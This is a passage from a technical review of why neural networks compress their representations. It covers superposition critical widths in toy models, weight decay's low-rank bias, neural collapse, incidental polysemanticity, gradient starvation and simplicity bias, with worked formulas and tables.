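When features are identical and sparse enough to share, the squaring model gives each of them the same capacity, m/n. The toy model with a ReLU output behaves differently at large scale. Guo and colleagues trained it on 10,000 independent features with the same importance, the same probability p of being active, and active values spread evenly between 0 and 2. On average, Ē = np features were active at once, with Ē = 50 in the main experiments.

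In narrow layers, the features split into two groups. Every direction started at length 1, but after training, those in one group had nearly equal lengths of order 1 and those in the other had shrunk almost to zero. Training had therefore removed the second group from the layer. Because the features were statistically identical, which ones the network dropped depended only on the random starting directions and random training batches.

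Guo and colleagues explain the split with what they call the partial random projection approximation. It has four steps:

1. Assume that the network stores r features along directions of equal length, with equal biases, and gives the other n − r features a length of zero.
2. Calculate the cost of a dropped feature, which is its variance, about 4p/3 for these values when p is small.
3. Treat the interference on each stored feature as normally distributed noise. Its variance is the number of active stored features, times the average square of their values, times the average squared overlap between directions. For that overlap, use the minimum that the Welch bound allows. When r is much larger than m, this is about 1/m, the value for random directions.
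4. Find the length and bias that minimise the cost of the stored features, and then the r that minimises the total.

If the number of active features is large but still small compared with m and n, the average loss per feature is roughly

L(r) ≈ (4p/3)(1 − r/n) + (2p²/3)(r²/(nm)) ln(1/p).

The first term is the loss from dropped features, which falls steadily as r increases. The second is the loss from interference, which grows with r² because each additional feature interferes with all those already stored. In a narrow layer, the second term starts to grow faster than the first falls before r reaches n, so the best solution leaves some features out.

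Returns to capacity in this model must increase at first and diminish only later. If a feature has only a tiny fraction of a dimension, the interference is larger than its signal, and a bias strong enough to remove the interference would also remove most of the signal. Spreading the width evenly over all features would leave every feature with this problem. The network does better by giving some features a useful amount of capacity and the rest none, though the features it stores still share dimensions.

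### The width at which everything fits

The value of r that minimises L(r) grows in proportion to the width until it reaches n. This happens at a critical width of about

m\* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē).

For 10,000 features with 50 active on average, the critical width m\* is about 265. Guo and colleagues treat their trained networks as storing every feature once the width reaches 350. The total number of features has little effect on m\* because it appears only inside the logarithm. With a million features and still 50 active on average, m\* is about 495.

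A simpler estimate compares the loss from dropping a feature with the loss from storing it alongside all the others. This gives only half the width, 132, because it leaves out the interference the feature adds to the others.

This relation resembles Ivanitskiy and colleagues' guarantee for on/off features, which covers about m/log n features active at random. The similarity suggests that the critical width reflects a limit on what one ReLU reading can recover. Compressed sensing has a limit of the same form.

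The next table applies the formula for L(r) to widths below and above the critical width, with n = 10,000 and Ē = 50.

| Width | Features stored | Loss, relative to storing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10% | 95% |
| 132 | 50% | 75% |
| 265 | 100% | 50% |
| 530 | 100% | 25% |
| 1,060 | 100% | 13% |

Well below the critical width, dropped features account for most of the loss, and widening the layer reduces the loss only slowly. Above the critical width, the loss comes from interference, and doubling the width halves it. Doubling the number of active features, Ē, roughly doubles the loss in a very narrow layer but nearly quadruples it in a wide one. Guo and colleagues call the change at the critical width a continuous phase transition because the fraction of features stored rises to 1 without a jump.

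The formula is only rough for narrow layers. It implies a constant 38 stored features per dimension below the critical width, but in the trained networks this ratio was highest around the transition. The full approximation, computed numerically without the simplified formula, closely matched the trained networks in both the number of stored features and the loss.

Guo and colleagues also checked the assumption about overlaps. They trained a variant in which all directions had to have the same length, and its average squared overlap reached the Welch minimum. Above the critical width, this variant had almost the same loss, lengths and biases as the unrestricted network. The assumption that interference is normally distributed was less accurate. In wider layers, the trained networks had fewer large positive errors, which the ReLU does not remove, than a normal distribution would produce, so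 their loss was slightly lower than predicted.

### Frequent features occupy more room

Real features differ in frequency. To model this, Guo and colleagues made the probability of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^(−ε). With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average one, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

As the layer widened, the network tended to store frequent features first and rare ones last. A dropped feature adds to the loss only when it is active, so dropping a rare one adds little. But storing it exposes its output to interference on all the inputs where it is absent. The layer must therefore be wider before the rarest features are worth storing, and the critical width rises with ε.

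The random projection approximation doesn't explain why the loss fell as ε increased. In the limit of many active features and a much wider layer, its formula depends only on the average frequency, because it assumes that every stored feature has the same room. Guo and colleagues therefore measured each feature's room, using leverage scores calculated from directions rescaled to length 1. When the width is small compared with the number of stored features, the squared overlaps of a feature with all the others sum to about 1/ℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is its leverage score, so a feature with twice the leverage score has about half the interference.

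In the trained networks, more frequent features had higher leverage scores. They also had shorter directions and biases closer to zero, since their readings needed less filtering. In the squaring model, by contrast, features with more room have longer directions. A calculation for small differences in frequency correctly predicted all three trends and showed that they lower the loss. It overestimated their size, which isn't surprising, because a feature five times as frequent as the average is far outside the calculation's valid range.

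### How far the result extends

The logarithmic law is more reliable than its constant. In the simplified formula, the critical width is proportional to 4σ²/(v̄² + σ²), where v̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of a feature's active values. This factor equals 1 in the main experiments. For on/off features, σ² is zero, so the formula gives a critical width of zero, which can't be right. The formula also predicts that the critical width rises as the values become more variable, but in the experiments it fell. The full numerical approximation reproduces that fall, so the error comes from the simplification.

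All the features in the main experiments were independent. Guo and colleagues also tested one kind of correlation, in which some inputs have many active features and others few, but every pair of features is equally correlated. With an average of 20 active features per input, they raised the variance in the number of active features from zero to 200. This variance is about 20 when features are independent. The transition remained, and the critical width increased with the variance.

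Correlations between particular features could have quite different effects. The approximation treats all interference as noise unrelated to the feature it affects, so it can't capture the constructive interference that Prieto and colleagues found between related words. If all features were always active together, a single direction could record whether they were active.

The choice of loss could matter as much. The compressed-computation network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned all its features, instead of half of them, when trained on fourth-power error, so a toy model trained on that loss would probably store all its features at a smaller width. Guo and colleagues did not test other losses or architectures, including the −log p loss used in language models.

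Features divide clearly into stored and dropped only when their frequencies differ moderately. Guo and colleagues found a clear transition up to an exponent ε of about 1. To test steeper distributions, they had to reduce the average number of active features to 1, because the most frequent feature would otherwise need a probability above 1. At ε = 2, the lengths of the directions decreased smoothly from the most frequent feature to the rarest, with no gap between stored and dropped features. Word frequencies in natural language follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, known as Zipf's law. If the features of text have a similar distribution, a language model would be near the edge of the range where features divide clearly into these two groups.

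## Why do networks compress even with width to spare?

A layer that is too narrow for its features must make them share dimensions or drop some. But networks also use few directions in layers with plenty of room. In such layers, many settings of the weights give the same loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. The starting weights, the noise from random batches and weight decay (the pull of all weights towards zero) also influence the outcome. They mostly produce compression in the second sense, low effective rank, but weight decay also changes how many features a layer stores.

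### Weight decay on two multiplied matrices

Consider a two-layer linear network whose output depends only on the product of its weight matrices, W = ABᵀ. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ is equivalent to adding the penalty

(λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

to the loss, where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. For a single mode with incoming weight a, outgoing weight b and strength u = ab, the penalty is λ(a² + b²)/2. A strength of 4 costs 8.5λ with weights of 4 and 1, but only 4λ with weights of 2 and 2. Since (a² + b²)/2 exceeds ab by (a − b)²/2, the lowest possible penalty for a strength of u is λu. Over all modes, the lowest penalty for the product W is λ times the sum of its singular values, a quantity known as the nuclear norm.

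With whitened inputs and squared error, each mode adds ½(s − u)² + λu to the total loss, where s is the mode's singular value in the data and u is its strength in the network. This is lowest at u = max(s − λ, 0). If a single matrix replaces the product, the penalty on a mode is (λ/2)u² and the best strength is s/(1 + λ). The table compares the best strengths in the two cases for λ = 0.5.

| Singular value in the data | Strength with two multiplied matrices | Strength with a single matrix |
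|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two-matrix network removes the weakest mode even though it has a free dimension to hold that mode. The pull toward zero stays at λ however weak a mode gets, so any mode with s below λ shrinks to zero. No mode disappears in the single-matrix network, because there the pull fades as the mode weakens.

Weight decay also removes the effect of large starting weights. It makes the difference a² − b², which would otherwise stay constant, shrink like e^(−2λt), so even the lazy network that started with a = 10 and b = 0 ends up with a ≈ b and loses its weak modes.

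The identity is well known in matrix completion, the problem of filling in a partly observed table. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proved a version for any differentiable loss. Every local minimum of the loss with weight decay on the two matrices corresponds to a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, among matrices of the rank that the factors allow. If the weights stay bounded, the gap between the two penalised losses shrinks exponentially during training, so the pressure towards low rank starts long before training converges.

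### Attention layers and single matrices

Transformers contain products of this kind. In an attention layer, the product of the key and query matrices determines which positions the layer reads from, and the product of the value and output matrices determines what it copies. Neither pair has a nonlinearity between its matrices.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay on the attention layers. Stronger decay clearly lowered the rank of both products, as predicted, even though the models used AdamW, a common optimiser for which the equivalence holds only under simplifying assumptions. Moderate attention decay also seemed to improve performance slightly. Whatever the decay on the other layers, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was lowest with an attention decay of 0.1, the strength used for GPT-3 and Llama 2. With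 a decay of 0.25 on the other layers, perplexity was 11.63 without attention decay, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25.

In the attention layers of Llama 2 7B, the weight-decay penalty almost equals the nuclear norm of the products of the weight matrices. Weight decay therefore probably pushed these products toward low rank during training, although the near-equality doesn't show how much their rank fell.

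Ordinary weight decay has no such direct effect on a single matrix, since it multiplies all the singular values by the same factor. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, replaced it with a rule that subtracts the same amount from each. In a 257-million-parameter language model, this reduced the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17, compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.1%. Many weak directions in these matrices therefore contribute little to prediction. When they instead pretrained a smaller model with ordinary decay and applied the rule only afterwards, reaching the same rank raised the loss much more.

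These results concern weights. A low-rank matrix produces outputs that vary in only a few directions, but a transformer adds those outputs to its existing hidden vector, which can vary in many other directions.

### Low rank without a penalty

Some low-rank structure appears without weight decay. One cause, described earlier, is that strong modes grow before weak ones when the starting weights are small. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys earlier evidence of low-rank structure in several kinds of matrix, including work by Huh and colleagues (2022) on the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between the hidden vectors of different inputs. Theorists first tried to explain such results by a preference for small norms. The survey concludes that norms may not be enough to explain them, but that a preference for low rank remains possible.

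There is also a simpler reason why a network with few outputs changes in few directions. The gradient for the first layer carries the errors at the K outputs back through the later weights, so in a linear network its rank is at most K. A smooth nonlinearity is almost linear near zero, so the gradient stays close to rank K while the weights are small. This approximation fails for a ReLU, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the weights are.

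In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 32 inputs and four classes. The middle 24 of the first layer's 32 singular directions changed very slowly with a smooth nonlinearity and noticeably more with a ReLU. For two-layer networks with smooth nonlinearities, the researchers proved a bound on how much each step can change the first layer outside a fixed subspace of 2K dimensions, where K is the number of classes. The proof assumes whitened inputs, a fixed second layer and small starting weights of equal size in all directions. In experiments, the weights of deeper networks also changed mostly within such subspaces under gradient descent, Adam and Muon.

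The Muon result is compatible with the high effective rank that Dragutinović and colleagues found for a simplified version of Muon, because an optimiser can stay within a subspace and still spread the weights evenly over it. The bound barely constrains language models, because they have tens of thousands of outputs, far more than the number of dimensions in most hidden layers.

Training on random batches can produce part of the effect of weight decay. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a weight that is a product of two factors, w = uv. A gradient step of size η multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is the slope of the batch's loss with respect to w. With η = 0.01 and g = 1, this difference falls by 63% in 10,000 steps. Batch noise keeps g from settling at zero, so the two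 factors become equal in size, as they do under weight decay. Aladrah and colleagues calculate that training then favours values of w near zero, assuming that this balancing is much slower than the changes in w. The effect disappears if the same value of w is best for every batch, because g then goes to zero.

Gradient descent can also favour small weights without noise or weight decay. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* for networks of one or two ReLU neurons fitted to high-dimensional random data. Training ends close to, but not exactly at, the smallest weights that fit the data. If the data varies equally in all dimensions, the gap is on the order of the square root of the number of examples divided by the number of dimensions. With 100 examples in a million dimensions, that is 0.01, up to a constant.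 But small weights in a single layer don't imply low rank (see the single-matrix column of the table), so this preference explains compression only when layers are multiplied together.

### Neural collapse

When training continues long after a classifier gets all its training examples right, the last hidden vectors of the examples in each class can gather at one point, with the points for different classes equally far apart around a common centre. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. Three classes form the same triangle as three features in the toy model. K classes occupy K − 1 dimensions, and the unit vectors from the centre to any two class points have a dot product of −1/(K − 1). With ten equally common classes and a width of 512, the effective rank is only 9. Full collapse is also compression in the third sense, because the last hidden layer no longer distinguishes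 between training examples of the same class.

Experiments on regression, where networks predict numbers instead of classes, separate the effect of weight decay from that of the loss. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained networks on the SGEMM dataset with four levels of weight decay. Even without decay, the part of the hidden vectors unrelated to the target shrank towards zero. Only the strongest decay, 0.001, made the weights line up with the hidden vectors, which implies low-rank weights. It also shrank the unrelated part in earlier layers.

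With weight decay on many layers, even neural collapse uses more directions than necessary. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) studies collapse across several layers in a simplified model where the hidden vectors entering those layers can be adjusted freely. Beyond two layers or two classes, collapse is no longer optimal in this model because weight decay favours solutions of even lower rank.

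The earlier calculation suggests why. For N multiplied matrices, the lowest penalty for a mode of strength u is (λN/2)u^(2/N). With two matrices, nine modes of strength 1 have the same total penalty as three modes of strength 3. With six matrices, the three stronger modes have less than half the penalty of the nine weaker ones. The penalty then depends more on the number of directions than on their strength. A network can tell K classes apart in far fewer than K − 1 dimensions. For example, if ten class directions are evenly spaced around a circle, an input pointing in one of those directions still scores highest for its own class, although neighbouring classes are harder to separate.

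Training still often ends in neural collapse. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy. They found that collapsed solutions are more common than the alternatives among the points where training can settle, and argue that this is why researchers see them so often.

### Features that share a neuron by accident

Features can also share a neuron when there are more neurons than features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to chance overlaps in the starting weights. They used a variant of the toy model with no biases and exactly one active feature per input, and added a penalty of strength λ on the sum of the hidden neurons' absolute activities. This penalty favours using few neurons for each feature.

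If we ignore interference and a constant factor, a positive weight v in a feature's direction w changes at the rate

dv/dt = (1 − |w|²)v − λ.

The growth term is proportional to the weight, but the penalty is the same for every weight. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.6 and 0.5 on two neurons and λ = 0.2. Then |w|² is 0.61, so the larger weight grows at a rate of 0.034 and the smaller one shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As |w|² rises, the factor 1 − |w|² falls and more weights start to shrink, until only one neuron still represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that started with the largest weight for it.

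In a layer of m neurons, two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and only one stays on the neuron. Otherwise, the features form an opposed pair, and the output ReLU removes their interference, so nothing in the loss separates them. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features.

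For 256 features, this formula gives 64 mixed neurons at a width of 256 and 4 at a width of 4,096, or 16 neurons per feature. Experiments between these widths matched the formula fairly well. The expected number of mixed neurons falls below one only when the width exceeds 16,384. Shi and colleagues discuss this effect separately from the sharing forced by a narrow layer.

The result depends heavily on features never occurring together. If both features of an opposed pair are active, they cancel each other, so separating them lowers the loss. Bal's experiment with 20 features in 20 dimensions included inputs where features occurred together and had no penalty on activity. The features seemed to share dimensions at first, but this disappeared with longer training. Real features that almost never occur together could still stay mixed for a long time, because the gradient that separates them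 would be very weak.

The penalty on activity is also essential. Without it, rotating the whole hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged, and the number of features on one neuron would have little meaning. Ordinary weight decay is also unchanged by such a rotation, so it can't replace the penalty, but noise can. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity also causes incidental polysemanticity. This fits with *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, in which Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that training with random noise effectively adds three terms to the loss and makes neurons fire sparsely.

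### Using weight decay to control superposition

When there are more features than dimensions, weight decay affects how many of them a network stores. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using the toy model with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. In the main runs, a feature's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, and each input had one active feature on average. The most frequent feature was therefore active in about 13% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.013%.

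Liu and colleagues varied the decay strength from −1 to 1. Positive values shrink every feature's vector at each step, while negative values pull its length towards 1. After training, most vectors had lengths near 0 or 1, so they counted a feature as stored if its vector was longer than ½. With strong decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. It stored nearly all 1,000 features when decay was weak or negative. Decay strength had the same effect whether feature frequencies fell steeply or gradually with rank.

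The toy model uses the same matrix to store and read features, so its output depends on the product WᵀW and the nuclear-norm identity applies. The penalty on a feature depends only on the length of its direction, but the benefit of storing it is proportional to its frequency. With these feature values and no interference or biases, plain gradient descent would store a feature only if its frequency p exceeded 3λ/16, which is about 2% of inputs at λ = 0.1. Liu and colleagues used a version of AdamW, which rescales the gradients, so the exact threshold doesn't apply to their networks, but the same trade-off explains why rare features disappear first.

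The loss alone would probably favour storing almost every feature at these widths. For 1,000 equally frequent features with one active on average, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives a critical width of about 7. This is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes many active features and the features here aren't equally frequent. But Liu and colleagues also found that, at equal width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss. So strong decay made these networks drop features that were worth storing. Negative decay isn't a neutral comparison, though, because it pushes the length of every direction towards 1.

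Whether weight decay increases compression depends on which sense of the word we use. In the first example, a hidden layer of width 3 could learn modes with singular values of 4, 1 and 0.3. When fully trained from small weights without decay, the layer has an effective rank of 1.99 and stores one mode per dimension. With λ = 0.5, its effective rank falls to 1.46, so it is more compressed in the second sense. But it now stores only two modes in three dimensions, and having fewer features per dimension is the opposite of superposition. It is also more compressed in the third sense, because inputs that differ only in the deleted mode now produce the same hidden vector.

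Correlated features can behave differently from independent ones, as the word clusters in Prieto and colleagues' text model showed. Weight decay can therefore discourage sharing between independent features and encourage it between correlated ones.

Language models also train with weight decay, yet Liu and colleagues find that these models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. They suggest the −log p loss may be responsible. A model can more easily give a rare token a low probability if the token's vector overlaps negatively with the others, which a vector of length zero can't do. They also suggest training with less decay could improve language models by increasing superposition.

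Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments offer little support for this suggestion. With no weight decay on the attention layers, raising it on the other layers from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 12.00 to 11.63. But weight decay also changes the speed and stability of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of superposition.

### Does training find the best packing?

Even without weight decay, gradient descent may stop at an arrangement that stores fewer features than the best one. Chen and colleagues examined this for six features in two dimensions by comparing stochastic gradient descent with Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, based on the data, and so doesn't have to follow a path from one setting to another. Its preferred arrangement is approximately the one with the lowest value of

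(number of examples) × loss + complexity × ln(number of examples).

Complexity here is the local learning coefficient, which for these shapes is half the number of independent weight changes that raise the loss. It is 7 for the basic pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. With few examples, the simpler pentagon is more probable. As the number of examples grows, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, so the hexagon becomes more probable because its loss is lower. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the switch occurred between 600 and 700.

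Gradient descent didn't make this switch. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian learner to prefer the hexagon, and started some of them near a square. Some runs moved from a square to a pentagon and then to a slightly better pentagon, but none moved from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon's loss is about 22% lower than the better pentagon's. The move may be possible but too unlikely at each step to have appeared in their experiments. They propose that each jump during training has a Bayesian counterpart, but that some Bayesian transitions, like this one, may have no counterpart in training.

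A poor arrangement of features probably matters less in wide layers. In two dimensions, storing one more feature means rearranging all the others. In many dimensions, the random directions that Borobia and colleagues tested cause nearly as little interference as the best arrangement, at least on average.

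## Why are some useful signals never learned?

A network can fail to learn a feature that predicts the target well even when its hidden layer has plenty of room. Once another feature explains the training examples, the loss provides little gradient for learning this one. Narrow layers, by contrast, drop features because storing them would cause too much interference. Failing to learn a feature for lack of gradient is compression in the third sense, because the network treats inputs that differ only in that feature as the same. Some features that seem lost are still represented, but with very little variance, which is compression in the second sense.

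### How one feature starves another

Suppose a network chooses between two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of a score f. The margin m = yf is positive when the answer is correct. The two-label version of the −log p loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), and under gradient descent each weight w changes at the rate

dw/dt = E[σ(−m) · y · ∂f/∂w],

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) now stands for the logistic function. The factor σ(−m) sets how strongly an example pulls on the weights. It equals the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label, so it plays the part of the prediction residual. The pull is 0.5 at a margin of 0, about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

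In the linear model f = w₁(3y) + w₂y, two features always agree with the label y, an easy one with value 3y and a harder one with value y. Both weights start at zero and are updated using the same derivative of the loss with respect to f. The easy feature's contribution to the margin grows nine times as fast, because its weight grows three times as fast and is multiplied by a value three times as large. The table compares the harder feature's contribution with what it would reach without the easy feature.

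| Training time | Margin | From the easy feature | From the harder feature | Harder feature trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 152 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 5.0 |

The harder feature never quite stops growing, but ten times more training adds only 0.2 to its contribution.

The effect is much stronger in a network that has to build its features from small initial weights. Suppose each feature has its own hidden direction, with equal incoming and outgoing weights whose product starts at 0.001. Each feature's growth rate is then also proportional to its current strength, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. The harder feature contributes only 0.012 when the margin reaches 5 and 0.015 when the margin reaches 10, even though the hidden layer has a direction available for it.

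*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related case, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) proved that when two features partly affect the same examples, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes weight decay and a network in the lazy regime, where its internal features barely change during training, so it doesn't cover the feedback in the last example.

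They also showed the effect in a network with 500 hidden ReLU neurons, trained on two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

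One remedy replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared output score, which limits how confident the easy feature can make the network. It was tested on coloured digits, where colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. However, the penalty was tuned on the test condition. Colour was also the better predictor during training, because deliberate label noise meant that digit shape matched the label only 75% of the time. The experiment shows that a different loss can change which features a network relies on, but it didn't test two equally predictive features.

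### Two features, one label

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images that varied in shape, texture and colour, with two of these properties each predicting the label perfectly. They trained the image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50, then fitted linear decoders to the hidden layers. When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was much easier to decode. When shape and texture both did, shape was easier. The same properties were already easier to decode in untrained networks, and training sometimes made the other property harder to decode than it had been before.

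In another experiment, a network could use an easy feature or a harder one that required computing an exclusive-or, which no single linear layer can do. The harder feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network relied on it when the easy feature was a poor predictor, but relied more on the easy feature once that feature agreed with the label 80% of the time.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found an even more extreme preference. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs. Each image in one of their datasets joined two pictures, either a handwritten 0 and a car or a handwritten 1 and a truck. Four large image networks learned to classify these pairs perfectly.

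To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half of each test image with the matching half of a randomly chosen image. Replacing the digits removed any relation between the networks' scores and the label, while replacing the vehicles left the distribution of scores essentially unchanged. One of the four networks reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable.

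Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more accurate ones are available. In one artificial dataset, a single threshold on one coordinate separated the classes with only 95% accuracy, while every other coordinate separated them perfectly but required several thresholds. Networks trained on all the coordinates used only the simple one and scored about 95% on test data. Networks trained without that coordinate learned the others and scored 100%.

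Gradient starvation alone can't explain this result, because the examples that the simple coordinate gets wrong still contribute to the gradient. But the networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had probably fitted many of these exceptions individually. Fitting them this way removes their contribution just as effectively.

A 2026 thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with a smaller network. Swapping the digits between classes produced an error rate of nearly 100%, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. Training with Muon did not help, even though it lets weak directions grow as fast as strong ones.

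Blocking the directions the network had already used did help. After each round of training, the method found the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix, reset the network and blocked all the directions found so far. In later rounds, exchanging the vehicles raised the error above 60%. The network thus learned the vehicles only when it had fewer directions available, which is strong evidence that width was not the obstacle. The method failed on larger image networks, though.

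### When more data changes the outcome

The results from 2020 suggest that an easy feature can win even when it is less accurate. Later work shows that this depends on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a solution is

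L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the solution, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits each label costs because the predictions are imperfect. A complex solution becomes cheaper than a simple one when

N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If the complex solution takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per label, the switch comes at 4,000 examples. If both features predict equally well, the saving is zero and no amount of data makes the complex one worthwhile. This fits the digits and vehicles, where both halves predicted the label almost perfectly. It also suggests why Hermann and Lampinen's network could rely on the less accurate feature, since it had only 256 training examples.

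Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits with an added watermark. As the data grew, the networks changed features in the same order as the ideal compressor. More data did not always make the networks more reliable. It first led them to favour digit shape over colour, but could later lead them to rely on watermarks that were useful only in the training environments. However, a real network doesn't directly minimise description length and may not find the shortest description.

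*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) varied accuracy and difficulty separately. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether an odd number of bits were 1 among a hidden subset of its input bits. Parities with more input bits are harder to learn. In one experiment, networks could use an 8-bit feature that agreed with the label 85% of the time or a second feature, whose size varied from 6 to 12 bits and whose agreement varied from 50% to 100%. With at least 80,000 examples, both a plain multilayer network and a small transformer used the more accurate feature in every case, even when it was harder to learn.

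Networks can still fail to use the better feature if it is hard enough to find. Paren combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. With 8,000 examples, the multilayer network and the transformer both fitted the training set almost perfectly, but they generally failed to use the perfect feature when it had 10 or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, the multilayer network improved, but the transformer often did worse, even after 100,000 steps.

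Some of these failures disappear with longer training. With a single 18-bit feature and 80,000 examples, the transformer scored 50.1% after 10,000 steps, no better than guessing, but 100% when allowed to train for up to 100,000 steps. Researchers therefore have to show that longer training doesn't help before they claim that a network never learns a feature.

### Never learned, faint or unused

When a feature appears to be missing from a network, the network may never have learned it, may have learned it but represent it with little variance, or may have learned it without using it for the task. Two measurements together can distinguish these cases.

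| Fate | Does a probe read it better than in an untrained network? | Does changing it alter the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No | No |
| Learned, with little variance | Yes | Yes |
| Learned but unused | Yes | No |

The comparison with an untrained network matters because a probe can succeed on random weights, as with the pairwise ANDs of Hänni and colleagues. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In the 2026 thesis, a probe on the hidden layers of five networks from early rounds classified the vehicles with 65.1% accuracy, even though those networks' outputs did not depend on them. Some of this accuracy could come from random weights rather than learning, and the thesis notes that the probe was large enough to inflate it. For networks from later rounds, the accuracy was 69.3% with a standard deviation of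 3.9 points, so the exchange test is much better evidence than the probe of a difference between the early and later networks.

Tests that change the feature can also miss that a network uses it. If a network uses two features and either one is enough for the right answer, randomising one may leave every answer unchanged. Shah and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the scores as well as the answers, since losing a backup feature should at least lower the network's confidence. Putting the two features in conflict, as the thesis did, can also expose a backup.

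Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) give a clear example of learned but unused features in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They first trained a network to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. They then trained new classifiers on its hidden vectors to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, even though the hidden vectors already encoded the hard one.

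### Variance is a poor sign of importance

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also shows that a network can use a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its internal representations. Each input had 32 binary values. The easy feature copied one of them, and the hard feature was the parity of four others. Each feature had its own output, so they did not compete to explain the same label, and the network learned both perfectly. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

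A tenfold difference in variance is only about a threefold difference in amplitude, because variance scales with the square of amplitude. The output layer can compensate with weights about three times larger. To check that the network used the hard feature's faint signal, Lampinen and colleagues moved the hidden vectors along that feature's direction. This reversed the answer about the hard feature for every test input without changing any answer about the easy one. The move needed was also smaller than for the easy feature.

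They identified several causes of unequal variance:

- **Learning order.** Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still had more variance.
- **Complexity.** A network can compute a parity through different intermediate patterns, which spreads its variance over several directions. When the researchers counted the variance of all patterns in the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Counting the patterns was not enough when both features trained together.
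- **Prevalence.** Features present in 10% of inputs had less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network learned all of them perfectly.

One explanation for the effect of prevalence is that frequent features receive more gradient updates, but part of the effect follows from how variance is calculated. A binary feature that is present with probability p has a variance proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 10%, so the rarer feature would have 64% less variance even if both had directions of the same length.

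In transformers, features also generally had more variance near the output if the model had to produce them earlier in a sequence or if they had more possible values. For example, the identity of a noun has more possible values than whether it is singular or plural.

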